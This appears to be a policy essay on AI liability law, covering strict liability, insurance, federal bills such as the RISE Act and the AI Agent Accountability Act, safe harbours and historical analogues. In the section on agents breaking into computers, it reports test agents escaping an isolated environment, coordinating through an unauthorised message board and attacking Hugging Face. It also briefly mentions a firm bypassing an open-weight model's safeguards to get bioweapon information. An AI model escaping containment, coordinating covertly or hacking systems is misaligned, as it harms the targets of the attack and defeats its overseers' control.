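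The amount of cover is a bigger problem. American nuclear operators have had to carry insurance since the 1950s, and a serious reactor accident would now draw on a fund of roughly $16 billion, most of it from levies on all the operators. Cover of that size would raise the share of expected harm that the $10 billion firm takes into account from 1% to 2.6%. For trillion-dollar disasters, an insurer would probably do more good by inspecting developers and refusing to cover those with poor controls than by paying claims.

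The model bill doesn't require insurance, and one clause might prevent it. The bill cancels any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a developer. This is meant to stop developers from passing liability to business customers, though as written it also covers liability insurance policies. A court would probably exempt insurers, because the summary makes clear that the aim is to protect smaller businesses, but a legislature copying the bill should add an exception for insurance.

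### When an agent breaks into a computer

Congress has focused on a danger that has already appeared. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR found more than 1,200 agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 had carried out the attack. Weil has this type of case in mind, since the attack did far less damage than agents with that ability might do.

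Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported that the White House wants lawsuits, not new rules, to keep AI safe, but experts doubt that existing law covers AI agents that attack computers without being told to. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflict over who pays. The main hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who knowingly or intentionally break into computers. If nobody told the agents to attack, it is hard to find a person with the necessary intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor, raised this difficulty at a Senate hearing on 30 September, covered in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He thought consumer protection law and state accident law could support civil claims, but also urged Congress to make developers strictly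 liable.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act the next day. It would amend the hacking statute and create both criminal and civil liability. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes a different test for each party:

| Who | When liable |
|---|---|
| Operator of an agent | It knowingly or recklessly lets the agent cause damage or loss by hacking |
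| Developer of an agent | It lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking, and knew or should have known that the agent could hack |

The test for developers is a form of negligence. Hawley had earlier spoken of "reckless" design, which would be harder to prove because it means the company ignored a danger it knew about. After the incidents of 2026, hardly any frontier developer could say it didn't know that agents can hack, so most cases would depend on what counts as reasonable safeguards. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was both developer and operator, and prosecutors could have pursued it as either.

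Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy said that executives might go to prison. The threat of prison deters executives even if the company has no money, which partly addresses the judgment-proof problem. But prison is a severe penalty under a test that careless but well-meaning staff could fail.

Representative Lori Trahan released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act as a discussion draft on 7 October, according to her press release, carried by Targeted News Service. The draft covers more than hacking. It would help third parties who have no contract with the developer. American negligence law often does not compensate such people when they lose only money, which could easily be the case for a shop whose website an agent knocks offline for a week.

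How much the CLAIM Act changes will depend on its standard of fault, which could still change because the bill is a discussion draft. If victims must prove that the developer was careless, the Act would mostly settle whether the developer owes strangers anything. If the developer were liable for its agent as an employer is for an employee, it would pay for the agent's misconduct even if it had designed and tested the agent carefully. On Tsoy's reasoning, letting strangers recover their losses should affect safety more than shifting losses between a developer and its customers.

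Neither proposal is likely to pass before this Congress ends.

### What developers would probably build

No legislature has enacted the model bill or either federal proposal, so the predictions below are inferred from their rules. The table leaves out the CLAIM Act, whose effects depend on its standard of fault.

| Choice | Model bill (strict liability) | Hawley–Murphy bill |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | More tests for rare disasters, including tests nobody requires | Tests of whether agents can hack or escape |
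| Default settings | No access to critical systems unless the developer approves | Narrow permissions and limited internet access |
| Refusals and age limits | More refusals on biology, weapons and infrastructure; identity checks, few new age limits | More refusals of hacking tasks, even from honest security testers |
| Record keeping | Evidence about what caused the harm and which developer contributed | Logs of what agents did, and proof of safeguards |
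| Losses passed to business customers | Higher fees and bans on risky uses, since indemnities are void | Terms that make the customer the operator |

Negligence and strict liability differ most on precautions that a court can't see. Suppose a developer can afford to pay for a $2 billion accident, and its new model has a 1% chance of causing one, for an expected cost of $20 million. An extra month of testing would cost $5 million and halve the chance, but no rival does it. As Lawfare explains, courts treat a failure to follow industry standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence, so a developer that does what its rivals do is fairly safe from liability and would skip the extra month. Strict liability would lead it to run the tests, even if no judge would have thought of them, because they cut its expected liability by $10 million.

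Strict liability would also lead firms to release less, or later. If the same model would earn $12 million before these costs, the developer would lose $3 million by releasing it, even with the extra tests, so it would wait until it could make the model safer more cheaply. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI bases its case for strict liability on this activity-level effect, which Shavell described.

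Strict liability would give staff less reason to avoid writing things down, because a memo rejecting a safer design wouldn't increase the compensation. The effect would be weak, since victims could add a negligence claim and seek punitive damages. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that developers' poor transparency makes it hard to establish liability at all, and propose documentation standards borrowed from fields such as nuclear energy and aviation software. The Hawley–Murphy bill would give developers a stronger reason to adopt such standards, because good records would help them prove that their safeguards were reasonable.

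### The case against strict liability

A developer that pays for all the harm its model does still doesn't receive all the benefit. If users of the delayed model would have gained $8 million more than they paid for it, its total value was $20 million, against $15 million for testing and expected harm. Strict liability would have kept a worthwhile model off the market. Under negligence, the developer would have released it without the extra tests. That is also a mistake, but in this example it is smaller than it looks, because the model would then only break even.

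The objection is stronger for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers can't monitor how people use them or withdraw them, and often charge no fee to which they could add the expected liability. The model bill makes developers liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release, including those caused by versions that other people have altered. Many developers would probably respond by no longer releasing the weights of their strongest models. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, which they say strengthen defences and transparency.

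Supporters can answer that a developer's last chance to prevent misuse is when it decides whether to publish a model, so it should weigh the risk then. 葉 also reports that the security firm Mindgard got past the safeguards of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and obtained dangerous information about biological weapons. For models that could really help someone kill thousands of people, the supporters' answer seems right to the extent that courts can reach the developer.

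An American court can order a Chinese developer to pay, but victims often can't collect the money. The model bill also exempts the American business that deployed the AI model, so victims might not be paid. The AI LEAD Act handles this case better because it makes the deployer liable when the developer is beyond the court's reach.

Users cause many losses too. At the September hearing, according to 葉, Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos described an AI model that guided attackers into a water facility's control network, where they tried more than 2,800 logins. The developer could have trained the model to refuse, and the facility could also have locked accounts after a few failed attempts, at almost no cost. If such an attack cut off a city's water, the model bill would make the developer pay for the disruption, and would not reduce the facility's own claim for leaving its network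 open. Reducing that claim would restore the facility's incentive to protect itself without affecting residents' claims against the developer.

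## Proposals that would limit what AI developers owe

Strict liability could keep useful AI models off the market, and some politicians think that ordinary accident law and state AI laws already threaten to do so. Their proposals would protect developers that publish documents about their models, whose models other people misuse, or whose models an approved body has certified. Other bills would stop states from regulating AI development at all. Congress had enacted none of these by early December 2026.

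### Immunity in return for published documents

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill known as the RISE Act, would protect AI developers when licensed professionals use their tools to serve clients. If an AI system missed a tumour on a scan and the patient's doctor relied on the result, the patient could still sue the doctor for carelessness, but she couldn't sue the developer if it had met the bill's conditions.

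Before release, the developer must publish a model card, which covers the sources of the training data, test results, intended uses and weaknesses. It must also publish the model specification, which contains the instructions that shape the system's behaviour, including hidden text that the system receives before a conversation and guidance for people who rate its answers. The developer may black out only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must give a written reason each time. It must also tell professionals clearly how the product is known to fail.

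The developer has 30 days to update these documents after it releases a new version or discovers a serious new way the product fails. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity for any later harm the delay causes. It has no immunity for recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud. The families suing over chatbots could continue their lawsuits, because the users dealt with the chatbots directly, without a professional in between.

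Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the bill in June 2025. In her office's press release, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), she denied that the bill creates "blanket immunity". She argues that professionals are responsible for their advice and can choose tools sensibly if developers disclose enough. In economic terms, she treats an informed doctor as the cheapest cost avoider.

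That works for mistakes a careful doctor would catch. But suppose a system reads 10 million scans a year and makes 100 errors, each costing a patient $1 million. In 30 cases the doctor is careless, so doctors and their insurers pay $30 million. In the other 70 the doctor does nothing wrong, and the patients bear the $70 million loss. An improvement costing $40 million would halve both kinds of error and prevent $50 million of harm. Doctors would save $15 million, so they would pay at most that much extra for the better system, which isn't enough for the developer to build it. If patients could claim the $70 million from the developer, the improvement would also save the developer $35 million. Together with the extra $15 million from doctors, that would make the improvement worth building.

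The bill also defines an error oddly. The definition covers false or misleading output only if a reasonable developer could have foreseen the harm, which is roughly when negligence law would hold the developer responsible. A mistake that causes unforeseeable harm seems to fall outside the immunity, unless the product also failed to perform as claimed.

The bill has attracted little support. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, listed no co-sponsors in April 2026, and PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* showed it still in committee in June. It will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it.

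### Misuse by other people

On 20 March 2026 the Trump White House published its recommendations to Congress, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The framework recommends that states not be allowed to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models", on the grounds that fifty different sets of state rules would hold back an industry that matters to national security. It also warns Congress against "open-ended liability" in laws to protect children. DHInsights, a health technology site, notes that this matches the view of Silicon Valley investors, who argue that broad liability would discourage investment in AI.

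A swindler who uses a chatbot to write convincing emails is more to blame than the chatbot's developer, but usually can't be made to pay. Shielding the developer from liability therefore leaves the loss with the victim or the victim's bank.

The shield would cover less than it first appears. Suicide is not unlawful conduct by a third party, so the shield would not affect the Raines' case against OpenAI. It also would not cover an agent that breaks into a computer without anybody telling it to. It could block claims like that of the Florida widow whose husband's killer had used ChatGPT, if "penalize" includes damages paid to victims and not only fines. The law firm Proskauer compares the idea with Section 230 in *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026), but notes that the new shield would limit only penalties under state law.

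The framework would let states keep enforcing "laws of general applicability", including laws against fraud and laws protecting consumers and children. Kraus (2026) explains in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation* that lawyers sometimes use this phrase for laws that don't single out a particular field. On that reading, ordinary negligence claims would survive, but laws written specifically for AI might not, including the California law that stops defendants from blaming an AI system for acting on its own.

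The administration wanted Congress to turn the framework into law by the end of 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported in March that technology companies had praised the framework but that a lack of consensus could doom it.

### Certified models

Under a certification safe harbour, a developer gets legal protection if its safety work passes inspection by an approved body. The best-known attempt was a California bill of 2025, SB 813. The original version would have had the state's attorney general approve private certifiers, and would have given certified developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Supporters argued that expert bodies could update their standards faster than legislators and judge models better than juries. In May 2025 a state Senate committee held the bill back, and California's two-year session has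 since ended, so supporters would need to introduce a new bill.

Certifiers may compete for developers' fees by being lenient. The United States avoids this risk with medical devices because a public agency checks them. In 2008 the Supreme Court decided in Riegel v. Medtronic that patients generally can't use state law to challenge the safety of a device that has passed the Food and Drug Administration's strictest review. The agency spent about 1,200 hours on each such review. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), by the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, found that lawsuits over these devices fell after the ruling. No American agency reviews AI models this way, and the White House framework opposes creating a new agency to write rules for AI.

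### Federal bills that override state law

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could not pass or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models", as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* quotes the draft. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and outsiders would audit them twice a year.

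Ordinary accident law doesn't target AI development, so most existing lawsuits would probably continue. But the draft would probably block states from adopting the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill, which covers companies based on how much computing power they use for training.

The draft was named the Great American AI Act. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Trahan later proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier to sue developers.

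In September, senators were discussing a different bargain. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that paired a duty of care with an override of state AI laws and a federal power to block unsafe models. Whether developers would owe less under this draft depends on who could enforce the duty. If only the government could sue, victims might lose claims that state laws now give them.

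Congress failed at least twice to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, according to *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. President Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on 29 November that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel state laws. If the group is right, only Congress can override those laws as developers want.

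### The plastic in the jaw implants

The main argument for all these proposals is that liability drives useful suppliers away. The best evidence for it comes from American medical implants.

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. Each one contained about five cents' worth of plastic from the chemical company DuPont. The joints began to break up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990. DuPont then faced 651 lawsuits on behalf of 1,605 patients and spouses. It had received a total of a few thousand dollars from the jaw joints. It won every case that went to trial, but defending itself took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

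Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. Dow Chemical stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992, and DuPont did much the same in January 1993. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly for fear of lawsuits. Many of the rest required customers to promise to cover the supplier's legal costs and prove they had the insurance to do it.

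In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (2019), Galasso and Luo measured how this affected the suppliers' customers. They sorted about 46,600 American medical device patents, applied for between 1985 and 1995, into some 2,700 narrow technical categories. They compared categories made up mostly of implants with the others, before and after 1990. They left out jaw and breast implants because those products' own failures could have discouraged research on them.

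After 1990, each implant category averaged 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 it would have averaged had it kept pace with the others, a shortfall of 36%. Patenting in the two groups had moved together before 1990, and the gap widened until 1995. Patenting by foreign firms, which could buy more easily from suppliers outside the United States, fell much less. Surgeons did not perform noticeably fewer implant operations, so a fall in demand doesn't explain the result. The plastics makers' own research did not decline.

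The study is strong evidence that the suppliers' fear of lawsuits reduced innovation by other companies, but weaker evidence of the total cost to society. Galasso and Luo estimate a loss of at least $4.1 billion a year from devices that nobody developed. The estimate doesn't fully account for the injuries some of those devices would have caused.

In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. It lets a supplier of materials or components get out of a lawsuit early if it had no part in designing, testing or making the implant and its material was not itself defective. Implant patenting recovered within four or five years. This suggests the Act helped but doesn't prove it, because device makers had also been finding new materials and offering suppliers better insurance.

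### Is an AI model like a plastic?

Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where the same thing could happen. A few large developers sell a general-purpose product to thousands of businesses, many of them start-ups that would go bankrupt after a serious accident. The developer would then be the only defendant able to pay damages, as DuPont was.

But DuPont kept winning because the problem lay in what Vitek made from its plastic, not in the plastic itself. When an AI system misses a tumour, the mistake often comes from the model itself. The RISE Act would protect the developer in that case, even though the 1998 Act does not protect a supplier whose own material was defective.

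DuPont could also leave the implant market with little loss of revenue, since implants brought plastics makers about 0.005% of what they earned from other industries. Selling access to models is a large part of an AI developer's business, so a developer is unlikely to leave the market altogether, but it might well drop a small and risky use such as reading medical scans. That possibility is the best argument for the RISE Act, which covers such uses.

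A developer that runs its model on its own servers can also see how customers use it, and can retrain the model or cut off their access. The developer of an open-weight model is much more like DuPont in this respect, since DuPont could do little once the plastic had left its factory.

Galasso and Luo (2024) studied lawsuits against the companies that designed the faulty devices, whose position is closer to that of a chatbot company. They followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. During mass litigation over a type of device, which typically lasted about seven years, the firms being sued were about 40% less likely to apply to launch new products of that type. Launches recovered soon after the litigation ended. The firms' patenting didn't slow, their other products were unaffected, and devices launched during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones. These were large companies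 that could survive seven years in court, so a start-up might do worse.

Together, the two studies support narrow protection from liability for suppliers whose product worked as it should, but not protection from claims over a company's own design.

### Price-Anderson: a cap with a fund behind it

The 1998 Act protected suppliers but provided no money for patients whose implant maker had gone bankrupt. Congress had earlier promised public money when it limited liability for nuclear accidents. In the 1950s, reactor makers and electricity companies would not risk their whole business on one accident, and private insurers would cover no more than $60 million. A 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident it considered would cause $7 billion in property damage. That year, the Price-Anderson Act capped liability for an accident at $560 million, 8% of that estimate, and promised up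 to $500 million of public money to help cover that liability.

Congress later replaced the public money with a levy on the industry. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country pays up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, which brings the industry's fund to $16 billion. After a serious release of radiation, the operator gives up most of its legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. The money also covers claims against suppliers, and victims don't have to work out which company was at fault.

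Within days of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, insurers began paying the expenses of evacuated families. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. In 2024 Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act for another 40 years.

The cap's effect on safety is hard to determine because it covers all American commercial reactors, and a federal agency also licenses and inspects them. The levy gives each operator a reason to worry about the others' mistakes. In 1979 the operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants, but the levy may not have been the reason, since the accident at Three Mile Island had just frightened the whole industry.

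A fund could fix the worst feature of the RISE Act. In the example of the scans, a levy of $7 a scan would raise the $70 million that patients would otherwise lose. If the levy fell as a developer's errors fell, the $40 million improvement would again be worth making. A 1986 law on childhood vaccines works somewhat like this, limiting lawsuits against manufacturers and using a tax on each dose to compensate injured people without proof of fault. However, the tax doesn't vary with each company's safety record.

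### What developers would probably build

| Choice | RISE Act | White House misuse shield | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The tests that rivals publish | Fewer tests of what criminals could do | The certifier's tests |
| Default settings | Separate editions for licensed professionals | Fewer restrictions on general use | The settings that the certifier checks |
| Refusals and age limits | Fewer refusals for professionals | Fewer refusals of requests that criminals might make, but more age checks | Refusals on the certifier's list of topics |
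| Record keeping | Public documents, with reasons for anything blacked out | Fewer logs of misuse | A file for the auditors |
| Losses passed to business customers | Professionals bear them by law, probably for lower fees | Deployers stay exposed and ask developers to share the cost | Customers insist on a certificate |

The age checks in the White House column come from another part of the framework, which asks Congress to require them for services minors are likely to use.

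Developers would almost certainly meet conditions that outsiders can check. Publishing documents is inexpensive, and the leading developers already release long reports on each model and general descriptions of how they want it to behave. A claimant could also easily prove that a model card was missing. YouTube likewise followed the steps required for protection from copyright claims.

Developers would give less attention to risks outside the conditions. Suppose a certifier's list includes a flaw that does $10 million of harm and would cost $3 million to fix. Another flaw does the same harm and would cost only $2 million to fix, but it isn't on the list. A certified developer would fix the first but have no legal reason to fix the second. Singapore's banks are in a similar position with scams that their list of duties doesn't mention.

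The RISE Act's 30-day deadline could make this worse. It runs from when the developer "discovers" a new kind of failure, so a developer that doesn't look for failures keeps its immunity unless a court finds the neglect reckless. Under negligence law, the developer would also be responsible for failures it should have found.

The federal override is harder to put in the table because its effect depends on what replaces the state laws. It would also remove the differences between states' AI liability laws, making it harder for economists to study how liability affects innovation. Much of what they know about that comes from comparing states whose laws differ.

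### Could a safe harbour make the weakest firms more careful?

Supporters of safe harbours can reply that liability does little to influence judgment-proof firms, which can't pay for all the harm they cause. Suppose a start-up with $1 million in assets has a 10% chance of causing a $20 million accident. Because it can lose only $1 million, its expected loss is $100,000. The tests listed in the safe harbour would cost $80,000 and halve the risk. Under strict liability, running them would reduce the start-up's expected loss by only $50,000, so it would skip them. If passing the tests brought immunity, its expected loss would fall by the full $100,000, so it would run them, reducing the expected harm to society by $1 million.

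Negligence law could have the same effect, but only if the start-up knew which precautions a court would accept. No court has yet settled that for AI. With a published list, the start-up would know exactly which precautions to take.

Now suppose a large developer has the same 10% risk and can pay the full $20 million. Under strict liability it would run the listed tests anyway, because they save it $1 million. It would also run an optional test costing $300,000, because that test halves the remaining risk and saves another $500,000. With immunity it has no reason to run the optional test. If the two firms had equal numbers of users, the safe harbour would still do more good than harm. But large developers have far more users, so dropping such tests would cause much more harm. A legislature could avoid this by offering the safe harbour only to small firms and requiring them to carry insurance.

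The RISE Act is meant to raise standards by requiring model cards at least as rigorous as those of a developer's "industry peers". That would force careless firms to catch up, but a leading firm would gain no extra immunity by doing better than its rivals. The standard would also fall if all developers published less. Nobody has tested this on AI companies. British payment firms with the worst scam records improved the most after the refund rule took effect, but those firms could pay the refunds and had no safe harbour.
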